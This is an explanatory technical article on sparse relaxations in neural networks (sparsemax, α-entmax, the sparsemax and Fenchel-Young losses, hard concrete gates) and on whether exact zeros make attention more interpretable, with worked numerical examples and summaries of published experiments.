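# Sparsemax, the hard concrete distribution and other sparse relaxations: exact zeros in differentiable models and what they buy for interpretability

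## Why does softmax never give an exact zero, and why want one?

A sparse relaxation replaces a hard choice in a neural network, such as which words of a sentence to use or which weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to keep, with an operation that can output exact zeros for whatever is left out. Unlike the hard choice, it can be trained by gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting each parameter slightly to lower the error. The two main families are sparse maps and random gates. Sparse maps, such as sparsemax, turn a list of scores into proportions, some of which can be exactly zero. Random gates, such as the hard concrete distribution, multiply part of the network by a random number that has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0. Researchers use both to save computation, to reduce overfitting, and in the hope that a model with fewer active parts is easier to understand.

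The operation that most networks use instead is softmax, and it cannot produce a zero at all.

### Scores, softmax and attention

Networks often have to turn a list of real numbers into a list of proportions. The real numbers are scores, also called logits, written z = (z₁, ..., zₙ). The proportions form a point of the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. For three items the simplex is a filled triangle. Each corner puts everything on one item, and the points with at least one zero are exactly those on the border. Softmax gets from scores to proportions by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

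softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(zₙ))

Four items with scores z = (1.2, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5) have exponentials of about 3.320, 2.226, 1.105 and 0.607. These add up to 7.257, so the softmax is about (0.457, 0.307, 0.152, 0.084).

Much of the interest in these proportions comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model pulls information from other positions in a text. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described an English-to-French translator that scored every source position before producing each French word. Softmax turned the scores into weights p₁, ..., pₙ, and the model used them to compute a weighted average p₁h₁ + ... + pₙhₙ, where each vector hᵢ represents a source position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made this averaging the core of the transformer, the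 architecture behind most current language models. In a transformer, each score is the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, divided by the square root of their dimension, and the weights multiply "value" vectors.

The weights are easy to read as importance, and people did so from the start. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as a grid, which shows the model skipping two words to match "zone" with "Area" when it translates "European Economic Area". Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention might also make models more interpretable.

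### Why every weight stays positive

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every softmax weight is too. The support of a probability vector is the set of its entries that are greater than zero, and softmax always has full support. Lowering a score does not help much. Drop the last score in the example from −0.5 to −10 and its weight falls to about 0.000007, which is tiny but still positive. The ratio of two softmax weights is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), so a true zero would take an infinite gap between scores. Engineers do put infinite gaps in by hand: to stop a position from looking at later words, Vaswani and colleagues set the forbidden scores to minus infinity. (Finite precision will also round a small enough exponential down to zero, though in ordinary single precision that takes a gap of about a hundred.)

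There is a second way to see it, which will matter for sparsemax. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, write softmax as the solution of an optimisation problem: among all points p of the simplex, find the one that maximises

p₁z₁ + ... + pₙzₙ + H(p), where H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + pₙ log pₙ).

The sum of products alone would put all the weight on the highest score. H is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when the weight is more spread out. Its slope with respect to pᵢ is −log pᵢ − 1, which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of weight onto an item that has none therefore always raises the objective, however low the item's score. Replacing the entropy with a term whose slope stays finite at pᵢ = 0 makes exact zeros possible.

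A single weight like 0.000007 may be negligible, but small weights add up over a long text. Suppose one word scores 5 points above each of 1,000 others. It gets a weight of about 0.13 and each of the others gets less than 0.001, yet together the others hold 87 per cent of the total weight. A reader who looks only at the one bright square in a plot of the weights misses most of what went into the average.

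### Why not just choose, or cut afterwards?

Picking the highest-scoring item and ignoring the rest gives exact zeros, but it gives gradient descent no signal about which way to move the scores. In the running example, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0). Raising the second score from 0.8 to 0.81 doesn't change this. The output stays the same until the second score passes 1.2, where it jumps to (0, 1, 0, 0). The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

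Picking several items instead of one leaves more options to try. Each of n items is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16 for four items and over a million for twenty. Niculae and colleagues point out that trying every option works well when the computation is feasible, as it is with eight options. It is not feasible for every subset of a network's weights.

A relaxation avoids this by allowing in-between answers, so that a small change in a score makes a small change in the output. The model must be able to make sensible use of a partial choice. Averaging two word vectors works, but Niculae and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that selects which of two quite different network architectures to run, where "half of each" has no useful meaning.

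A model sometimes needs to attend to more than one word. Bahdanau and colleagues note that to translate "the man" as "l'homme", the model has to look at "man" as well as "the" before it can choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". If it could attend to only one word, it would lose information it needs for the translation. Ideally, it would put some weight on each of those two words and zero on the rest of the sentence.

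The other shortcut is to train with softmax and delete the small weights later. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, the paper that introduced sparsemax, describe truncation below a threshold as common practice. Here is what it does to the example with a threshold of 0.1:

| Score | Softmax weight | After cutting and rescaling to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.457 | 0.499 |
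| 0.8 | 0.307 | 0.335 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.166 |
| −0.5 | 0.084 | 0 |

Dropping the small weights can change the output, because each weight multiplies a value. If the four values are 1, 1, 1 and 10, the average falls from about 1.75 to 1. The later layers were trained with the original average and now receive a different number. In the thousand-word example above, a threshold of 0.001 would remove 87 per cent of the average.

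The same goes for removing a network's own weights, or pruning. Pruning often works, and *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which introduced the hard concrete gate, cites several results in which networks lost many of their weights without losing accuracy. But accuracy is an average over many inputs, and the effect of removing a weight varies enormously. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero in four small language models and measured the change in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The changes ranged from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001. This variation matters more than accuracy to anyone trying to understand the model, because an explanation of the pruned network describes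 a network that nobody trained. Further training can repair the damage, but by then the network may have learned a different way to do the task, so it seems better to have the zeros there during training.

### Paying for what is kept: L0 and L1

One way to get zeros during training is to penalize non-zero entries. The L0 penalty adds λ to the training loss for each non-zero entry, whatever its size, so a weight of 0.01 adds as much as a weight of 50. The more familiar L1 penalty, used in the Lasso, adds λ times the absolute value of each entry.

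L0 and L1 penalties can both produce exact zeros, but L1 also shrinks the parameters it keeps. Suppose the data loss for a parameter θ is ½(θ − a)², which is smallest at θ = a, and the penalty has weight λ = 1. With a = 3, the L1 penalty |θ| pulls the parameter down to 2, where shrinking it further would raise the data loss faster than it lowers the penalty. The L0 penalty is 1 for any nonzero value, so the total loss is 1 if the parameter stays at 3 and 4.5 if it is set to zero. L0 therefore leaves it at 3. With a = 0.5, both penalties set the parameter to zero. Louizos and colleagues give L0's lack of shrinkage as the difference between the two penalties. This is attractive for interpretability because L0 decides whether a part stays in the model without also distorting how strongly it acts.

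Neither an L1 nor an L0 penalty has any effect on softmax attention weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so their L1 norm is always 1. Softmax also makes every weight positive, so the L0 count is always n, the number of weights.

L0 counts the nonzero weights, so it is flat except for a jump at zero and, like the hard choice, gives no useful gradient. A network with |θ| parameters also has 2^|θ| patterns of kept and dropped weights, which is too many to search. Louizos and colleagues avoid both problems by multiplying each weight by a random gate and penalising the probability that the gate is open. That probability can change smoothly even though each gate is either open or shut.

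Random gates also need the reparameterisation trick. If a network samples a number Z from a distribution, the loss depends on that distribution's parameters, but the sampled number carries no derivative with respect to them. The trick takes the randomness from a separate source that has no parameters. To sample from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the network draws U from the standard normal distribution and computes Z = m + σU. Z has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of m and σ, with derivatives 1 and U, so gradient descent can adjust both. This fails for a coin flip. The network can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set Z = 1 whenever u is below π, but raising π from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves Z unchanged for 99 draws in 100, so for a given draw the derivative is again zero almost everywhere. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) attributes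 this to the discontinuity of discrete states and proposes a smooth substitute for the flip, also known as the Gumbel-softmax distribution. Its samples never quite reach 0 or 1, so hard concrete gates modify it to produce both values exactly.

### What the zeros ought to buy

Exact zeros could make a model easier to interpret because when pᵢ = 0, the term pᵢhᵢ drops out of the weighted average and nobody has to inspect it. When Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax, they claimed that exact zeros help to identify which variables are potentially relevant to a decision, "making the model more interpretable". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, recommends training attention to be sparse because diffuse attention patterns are difficult to interpret and audit. But "more interpretable" can mean at least three things here, and evidence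 for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Exact zeros can leave fewer entries to read, which is easy to check by counting. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a given behaviour) roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models at the same loss. Exact zeros do not make the remaining entries readable, though. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call the zero weights "trivially interpretable" because they do nothing, and treat the surviving weights as the open question. They leave the zeros out of their success rates, which is sensible because counting them would make any network with 99 per cent zeros appear 99 per cent understood.

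It can also mean a faithful list, one that reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning the model never used.

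A zero in an attention vector is faithful in a narrow sense, because the vector it weights did not enter that average. It is a much bigger step to conclude that the model did not use the word. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention usually acts on internal representations, and that the representation at one position already mixes in information from other words. A word with weight zero can therefore still affect the answer through a neighbouring word's representation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims of inherent interpretability need testing like any other claim.

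Finally, it can mean a list that helps a person predict the model's behaviour or catch its mistakes. Usefulness in this sense neither requires faithfulness nor follows from it. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful but no use to anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So if people perform better with sparse explanations in a study, that is evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

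Faithfulness is also the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare with the explanation. Researchers use proxies, such as erasing the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever meet a strict standard of faithfulness, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

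## How does sparsemax produce exact zeros?

Sparsemax takes the list of scores as a point in space and returns the nearest point of the probability simplex. Martins and Astudillo define it as

sparsemax(z) = the point p of the simplex that minimises ‖p − z‖²,

where ‖p − z‖² is the squared Euclidean distance, (p₁ − z₁)² + ... + (pₙ − zₙ)². The scores of the running example, z = (1.2, 0.8, 0.1, −0.5), are not on the simplex, since they add up to 1.6 and one of them is negative. The nearest point that is on it is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 0.76. The softmax of the same scores is about 1.14 away, and putting everything on the first item, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.94 away.

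With three items, the simplex is a triangle, and sparsemax returns the point of the triangle nearest to z. If the perpendicular projection of z onto the triangle's plane lands inside the triangle, sparsemax returns that projection and no entry is zero. If it lands outside, the nearest point is on an edge, which gives one zero, or at a corner, which gives two. Zeros are therefore common but not guaranteed. *SSN* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example z = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is already on the simplex, so sparsemax returns it unchanged.

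(The name is slightly off. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, calls the map "sparseargmax", because it approximates the choice of the largest entry and not the largest value.)

### The threshold

Multiplying out the square shows how close sparsemax is to softmax. The squared distance equals ‖p‖² − 2(p₁z₁ + ... + pₙzₙ) + ‖z‖², and the last term does not depend on p. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising

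p₁z₁ + ... + pₙzₙ − ½(p₁² + ... + pₙ²).

The quadratic term takes the place of softmax's Shannon entropy, and its slope at pᵢ = 0 is 0 instead of infinite. An item with no weight now offers a gain of only zᵢ per unit of weight, which may be less than the loss from taking that weight away from another item. (*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) later put both maps into one family, α-entmax, by varying this extra term.)

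To solve the problem exactly, Martins and Astudillo use Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that enforce the constraints. The multiplier τ enforces that the entries sum to 1, and a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry enforces pᵢ ≥ 0. At the optimum, every i must satisfy

pᵢ − zᵢ + τ − μᵢ = 0 and μᵢpᵢ = 0.

If pᵢ is positive, the second equation forces μᵢ to be 0, and the first then gives pᵢ = zᵢ − τ. If pᵢ is zero, the first equation gives μᵢ = τ − zᵢ, and since μᵢ cannot be negative, zᵢ is at most τ. One formula covers both cases:

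sparsemaxᵢ(z) = [zᵢ − τ]₊,

where [x]₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Every score at or below the threshold τ becomes exactly 0, and every score above it drops by τ. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, describe this as a rigid shift: mark the scores on a number line and slide them all together until the ones to the right of zero sum to 1. Only one position does this, so τ is unique.

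If the k highest scores survive, then they must sum to 1 after each has dropped by τ, so τ = (their sum − 1)/k. That leaves k to find. The algorithm sorts the scores from high to low and asks of each one whether it lies above the threshold that would apply if it were the last to survive:

| k | k-th highest score | Threshold if the top k survive | Is the score above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | yes |
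| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.367 | no |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.15 | no |

The last "yes" is at k = 2, so τ = 0.5 and the output is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang prove that the answers never switch back to "yes" after the first "no", so the algorithm can stop there. They also trace the algorithm to papers from as early as 1984. Martins and Astudillo later made the projection usable inside a neural network.

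Sparsemax differs from cutting off small softmax weights in two ways. The threshold τ is computed from the scores, so nobody has to choose it. Also, a weight shrinks smoothly to zero as its score approaches τ, whereas a cutoff at 0.1 makes a weight jump from 0.1 to 0. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) recommends sparsemax for picking a language model's next word because it gives unlikely words a probability of exactly zero without a hand-set cutoff.

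### Gradients inside and outside the support

To train through sparsemax, gradient descent needs its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every score. Let S be the support, |S| the number of items in it, and s a vector with 1 for each item in S and 0 for the rest. The two Jacobians are

J_sparsemax = Diag(s) − ssᵀ/|S|
J_softmax = Diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where Diag turns a vector into a matrix with that vector on its diagonal. In the example, the sparsemax Jacobian has 0.5 on the diagonal for the first two items, −0.5 where they cross, and zeros everywhere else. It does not depend on how large the surviving weights are. As long as the support stays the same, sparsemax is a linear function of the scores. It has no derivative at the points where an item enters or leaves the support, but a network almost never lands exactly on one.

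During training, the later layers send back an upstream gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight pᵢ. Multiplying it by the Jacobian gives the derivative with respect to each score. For sparsemax this amounts to subtracting the average over the support from each surviving entry and setting the rest to zero. Suppose the upstream gradient is (1, 0, 2, 0):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
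|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream gradient | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the scores, sparsemax | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the scores, softmax | 0.109 | −0.234 | 0.189 | −0.064 |

The third item has the largest upstream gradient, but with sparsemax its score gets a gradient of zero. This does little harm here, because a positive upstream gradient means that weight on the third item would raise the loss, and the item already has none. A negative upstream gradient is more of a problem. If the upstream gradient is (1, 0, −2, 0), giving the third item some weight would lower the loss. Softmax gives the third score a gradient of about −0.328, so the next step of gradient descent raises it. Sparsemax still gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), which leaves the third score unchanged.

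Softmax can have this problem too, because its gradient for a score is proportional to the item's weight. An item with a weight of 0.000007 and an upstream gradient of 2 gets a gradient of less than 0.00002. The two maps therefore differ most for items with intermediate scores, such as the third one here, which softmax gives 15 per cent of the weight.

The zero gradient outside the support S also reduces computation. The forward pass identifies S, and Martins and Astudillo point out that the backward pass then takes time proportional to |S| rather than to the number of items. They concede that the forward pass may suit graphics processors less well than softmax does, because it needs a sort or a similar selection step.

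### Can a zeroed item come back?

Whether an option can recover after its weight reaches zero depends on where the scores come from. Shao and colleagues let each layer of an image network choose among three ways of normalising its activations. The scores for the three options were free parameters that gradient descent adjusted directly, and a stricter version of sparsemax, which ends up selecting a single option, turned them into weights. They observe that an option whose weight reaches zero stays at zero, and they count this as an advantage because it keeps the selection stable.

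When the scores are free parameters trained by plain gradient descent, an item that sparsemax has set to zero stays at zero. Its score has a gradient of zero, so it does not change. The gradients of the nonzero items' scores always sum to zero, as 0.5 and −0.5 do above, so a step leaves the total of those scores unchanged. The threshold therefore stays the same, or rises if one of those items drops to zero, but it cannot fall.

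In attention, the network computes the scores from word vectors using weights that all positions share, so an update caused by one word changes the scores of others. Suppose each score is the dot product of a shared weight vector w = (1.2, 0.8) with an item's own vector, and the four item vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.45, 0.8) and (−0.75, 0.5). This gives the scores of the running example. With the upstream gradient from the table, the gradient of w is (0.5, −0.5), and a step of size 1 moves w to (0.7, 1.3). The scores become (0.7, 1.3, 0.725, 0.125), and sparsemax returns (0.125, 0.725, 0.15, 0). The third item regains weight, although its own score received no gradient, because its vector resembles that of the second item, whose score the step was meant to raise. This is a side effect, since weight on the third item raises the loss in this example.

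An item can also return without any change to its score if the threshold drops. Other training examples might lower the first two scores to 0.6 and 0.5 while the third stays at 0.1. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to about 0.067, and the third item gets a weight of about 0.033. Sparsemax attention can therefore recover from an early mistake, but only indirectly, and the items that return may not be the useful ones.

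### Two items: the hard sigmoid

With two items, softmax and sparsemax depend only on the difference between the scores, because adding the same number to both scores changes neither output. Let t be the first score minus the second, and set z = (t, 0). Softmax gives the first item a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the sigmoid function. If sparsemax gives both items nonzero weights, those weights differ by t and sum to 1, so the first is (t + 1)/2. The first weight is exactly 0 when t ≤ −1 and exactly 1 when t ≥ 1, so its graph is a "hard sigmoid", a straight ramp between two flat stretches.

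The ordinary sigmoid is only about 0.73 at t = 1. The ramp is also steeper, with a slope of ½ compared with at most ¼ for the sigmoid. The slope is exactly zero outside the ramp, which is the simplest case of the missing gradient.

### A loss function that tolerates zeros

Sparsemax can also be the last layer of a classifier, where the items are the possible labels. Classifiers normally train on the negative log-likelihood, −log pₖ, where k is the true label, but this loss is infinite if sparsemax gives the true label a probability of zero. A single such example makes the likelihood of the whole training set zero.

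Adding a small constant to every probability keeps the logarithm finite, but Martins and Astudillo reject this because it makes the loss non-convex, so a local minimum may not be the global one. It would also leave the true label without a gradient whenever its probability is zero, which is when the prediction is most wrong.

They start from the gradient instead. For softmax, the gradient of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the scores is softmax(z) − δₖ, where δₖ has a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. A training step moves probability from where the model put it to where it belongs. They looked for a loss whose gradient is sparsemax(z) − δₖ, and found

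L(z; k) = −zₖ + ½ Σ (zⱼ² − τ²) + ½, with the sum over the labels j in the support.

In the running example, the loss is 0.09 if the first label is correct, 0.49 for the second, 1.19 for the third and 1.79 for the fourth. If the third is correct, the gradient is (0.7, 0.3, −1, 0). Gradient descent then pushes the true label's score up strongly even though its probability is zero, so the loss provides a gradient where the lack of one would do the most harm. Wrong labels with zero probability, such as the fourth, still get no gradient. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) later generalised this construction to many other maps.

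The sparsemax loss is convex and has a margin, which means it is exactly zero once the true label's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. The log-likelihood loss of softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even on examples that the model already gets right. The sparsemax loss is also differentiable everywhere, unlike the hinge loss of support vector machines (an older type of classifier), which has the same margin but also has a kink.

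With two labels, let t be the true label's score minus the other label's score. The loss is 0 for t ≥ 1, (t − 1)²/4 for t between −1 and 1, and −t for t ≤ −1. Statisticians already knew this curve as the modified Huber loss. It comes from robust statistics, where a penalty that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones limits the influence of any single outlier.

The margin also matters for optimisation. In *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025) studied linear classifiers on two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly. They proved that gradient descent on the two-class sparsemax loss converges with any fixed step size, and that the number of steps needed to bring the loss below ε grows like 1/√ε, compared with 1/ε in the classical analysis. They credit the margin for the better rate. The proof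 does not cover deep networks or overlapping classes.

### The 2016 experiments

Martins and Astudillo first tested the sparsemax loss on synthetic data. They generated "documents" by mixing the vocabularies of several topics, and trained linear models to recover the topic proportions from the words. They used 10 or 50 possible topics, 1,200 training documents and 1,000 test documents. The sparsemax and softmax losses did about equally well on short documents. Once the average length passed 400 words, sparsemax had consistently lower error, because it began to correctly identify which topics were absent. This setup is close to a best case for sparsemax, since the true proportions contained exact zeros by design.

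They then tested the classifiers on five real datasets in which an example can have several labels. The baselines were a separate yes-or-no (logistic) classifier for each label and a softmax classifier, both with a tuned probability cutoff. The sparsemax classifier predicted every label to which it gave a nonzero probability. It still needed some tuning, because first multiplying the scores by a constant to make the output sparser improved the results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model predicts. The first number in each cell pools all decisions, and the second averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

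| Dataset (number of labels) | Logistic | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 70.96 / 72.95 | 74.01 / 75.03 | 73.45 / 74.57 |
| Emotions (6) | 66.75 / 68.56 | 67.34 / 67.51 | 66.38 / 66.07 |
| Birds (19) | 45.78 / 33.77 | 48.67 / 37.06 | 49.44 / 39.13 |
| Reuters (103) | 81.19 / 60.02 | 79.47 / 56.30 | 80.00 / 61.27 |
| CAL500 (174) | 48.88 / 24.49 | 47.46 / 23.51 | 48.47 / 26.20 |

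Sparsemax had the best score in four of the ten comparisons, and the other two methods each had the best score in three, so the three methods were roughly tied. All four of sparsemax's wins were on the three datasets with 19 or more labels, and Martins and Astudillo suggest that it suits problems with many labels. But two of those datasets are small, with 100 test examples in CAL500 and 322 in Birds.

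Sparsemax did worse overall in a much later comparison with far larger sets of options. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, trained recommender systems, which rank a catalogue of items for each user, on three public datasets. With matrix factorisation, a simple model, the sparse losses were competitive and needed fewer passes through the data, though each pass took longer. With the two more expressive models, they did significantly worse than softmax and needed smaller learning rates to avoid diverging.

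Pu and colleagues attribute the need for smaller steps to sparsemax's steeper slope, and the poor results to the missing gradient for wrong items with zero probability. In theory, the sparsemax loss still gives the correct ranking at its minimum, so on their account the difficulty is in reaching that minimum. Their results with Rankmax support this. Rankmax also produces exact zeros, but it never assigns zero to a wrong item that scores at least as high as the correct one, and it performed better than sparsemax. So which items lose their gradient seems to matter more than whether any do.

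The last of the 2016 experiments used sparsemax in an attention mechanism for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The data were 570,000 pairs of English sentences. A recurrent network, which reads words one at a time, processed both sentences in each pair, and attention then selected words from the premise. Test accuracy was 82.20 per cent with sparsemax, 82.08 with softmax and 80.99 without attention. On the development set, softmax was ahead by 82.86 to 82.52, so the two are best regarded as tied.

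Martins and Astudillo supported their claim about interpretability with four example sentences. In one, a boy "rides on a camel", and the hypothesis was that a boy is riding an animal. Only "rides", "on" and "camel" had nonzero weights. In another, a girl wears a pink coat, and the hypothesis was that she is wearing a blue jacket. The model kept "a pink coat" but also "yellow", which described her toy golf club. The model classified all four examples correctly, but nobody tested whether the selected words determined its answers.

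## How can the amount and pattern of sparsity be controlled?

Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse its output should be. Later methods add such a setting, or favour certain patterns of zeros, such as those that keep unbroken runs of words.

### α-entmax: from softmax to sparsemax

Softmax and sparsemax both pick the point p of the simplex that maximises

p₁z₁ + ... + pₙzₙ + H(p),

and they differ only in H, which is the Shannon entropy for softmax. For sparsemax it is the Gini entropy, ½ Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which on the simplex equals ½ − ½ Σ pⱼ², the quadratic term from before plus a constant. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* connects the two through the Tsallis entropies, a family with one parameter α:

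H_α(p) = Σ (pⱼ − pⱼ^α) / (α(α − 1)).

H_α is the Gini entropy at α = 2 and approaches the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. α-entmax returns the distribution that maximises the objective containing H_α.

The slope of H_α with respect to pⱼ is 1/(α(α − 1)) − pⱼ^(α−1)/(α − 1). At pⱼ = 0 the slope is finite for every α above 1, which is what makes exact zeros possible. At the optimum, the score plus the slope must be the same for every item with nonzero weight, since otherwise moving weight between two of them would raise the objective. Solving that condition for pᵢ gives

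α-entmaxᵢ(z) = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)),

where τ is the one number that makes the weights sum to 1. An item gets exactly zero if its score is at or below τ/(α − 1).

With α = 1.5 the formula becomes [zᵢ/2 − τ]₊². The halved scores of the running example are (0.6, 0.4, 0.05, −0.25) and τ is about −0.181, so the first weight is (0.6 + 0.181)², or about 0.610. Here are the same scores at four values of α:

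| α | Weights | Nonzero weights | Scores that get zero | Lead needed to take all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | (0.457, 0.307, 0.152, 0.084) | 4 | none | infinite |
| 4/3 | (0.559, 0.329, 0.095, 0.017) | 4 | −1.27 or lower | 3 |
| 1.5 | (0.610, 0.337, 0.053, 0) | 3 | −0.36 or lower | 2 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | (0.700, 0.300, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 or lower | 1 |

The row for α = 4/3 has no zeros because an α above 1 allows zeros but doesn't guarantee them. The last column is 1/(α − 1), which is how far the top score must be above every other score for its item to take all the weight.

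Values of α between 1 and 2 also ease the missing-gradient problem a little. The Jacobian has the same form as sparsemax's, but the vector s now has the entry pᵢ^(2−α) for each item in the support, so the gradient depends on how large the weights are. With the upstream gradient (1, 0, −2, 0), the third score's gradient was zero under sparsemax and −0.328 under softmax. With α = 1.5 it is about −0.508, because the third item is still in the support. The fourth item is outside the support, so its score still gets a gradient of zero.

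### Finding the threshold

Softmax needs no threshold, and for two other values of α there are exact algorithms based on sorting. If the k highest scores survive, then "the weights sum to 1" is an equation in τ, which is linear for α = 2 and quadratic for α = 1.5. The solution of the quadratic is

τ = M − √((1 − S)/k),

where M is the mean of the k highest halved scores and S is the sum of their squared deviations from M. The right k is the one for which τ lands between the k-th and the next halved score. In the example, k = 1 gives −0.4 and k = 2 gives −0.2, both too low because the next score lies above them. With k = 3, τ is −0.181, which lies between 0.05 and −0.25.

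Other values of α generally need bisection. The algorithm multiplies all scores by α − 1 and starts with an interval that must contain τ. The lower end is the highest scaled score minus 1, where the top item would get a weight of 1, so the total would be at least 1. At the upper end, the largest of the n weights would be 1/n, so the total would be at most 1. The algorithm tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the solution and repeats. For the example at α = 1.5, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.1, and twenty halvings shrink it to less than a millionth. A final division makes the weights sum to exactly 1.

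Replacing softmax slowed training modestly in a German-to-English translator with a vocabulary of 17,993 items. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports training speeds of 14,500 words per second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact algorithm for α = 1.5 and about 10,500 with bisection.

### A matching loss for any entropy

Martins and Astudillo derived the sparsemax loss for that one map. Blondel, Martins and Niculae give a general recipe in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*. Take the objective that defines the map, find its highest value on the simplex, and subtract its value at the correct answer y:

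L(z; y) = max over p of [p·z + H(p)] − [y·z + H(y)],

where p·z is short for p₁z₁ + ... + pₙzₙ.

For sparsemax in the running example, the objective reaches its maximum of 1.08 + 0.21 = 1.29 at (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). If the first label is correct, y is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the objective there is 1.2, because a vector with a single 1 has no entropy. The loss is the difference, 0.09, which matches the sparsemax formula. With the Tsallis entropy at α = 1.5, the loss is 0.228. With the Shannon entropy, it is 0.782, which is the ordinary log loss, −log 0.457.

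The loss cannot be negative, since the maximum is at least as high as the value at y. For these entropies, it is zero only when the map's output is exactly y. It is convex in the scores because a maximum of linear functions is convex and the subtracted part is linear. Its gradient is the map's output minus y, as with the sparsemax loss. Penalising the squared distance between sparsemax(z) and y would be less safe because that penalty may be non-convex. Blondel and his co-authors show that half of this squared distance never exceeds the Fenchel-Young loss.

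For α-entmax, the loss reaches zero once the true class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1), the value in the last column of the table above. The same construction also works when y is a set of proportions. If H is zero, it gives the perceptron loss.

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* tested these losses on recurrent translation models for three language pairs, in both directions, with the same α in the attention and in the output layer. The measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. The models with α = 1.5 had the best score in all six cases, 0.33 to 1.03 points above softmax, while sparsemax was below softmax in five of the six. On German to English, the average numbers of nonzero entries were:

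| | Source positions attended to | Possible next words |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.25 | 17,993 |
| α = 1.5 | 5.55 | 16.13 |
| Sparsemax | 3.75 | 7.55 |

The gain seems to come mostly from the output layer. When the output and attention values of α varied separately, accuracy peaked at an output α of about 1.33 and fell clearly above that, while the attention α made hardly any difference. Attention can therefore be made sparse for interpretability without hurting accuracy, but the higher BLEU scores are not evidence that sparse attention improves translation.

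### Learning α for each head

A transformer runs many attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and tuning α by hand for each would be impractical. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) made α a trained parameter of each head. They set α = 1 + sigmoid(a), which keeps α between 1 and 2, and trained a by gradient descent along with the network's weights. Their models had 6 layers, each with 8 heads for each of three kinds of attention, so this added only 144 parameters.

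Training α requires the derivative of each weight with respect to α, which is awkward because τ changes with α too. Correia and colleagues found a closed form. Let hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ, and let qᵢ be pᵢ^(2−α) divided by the sum of these powers over the support. For α above 1, the derivative of pᵢ is

(pᵢ − qᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (hᵢ − qᵢ Σhⱼ)/(α − 1).

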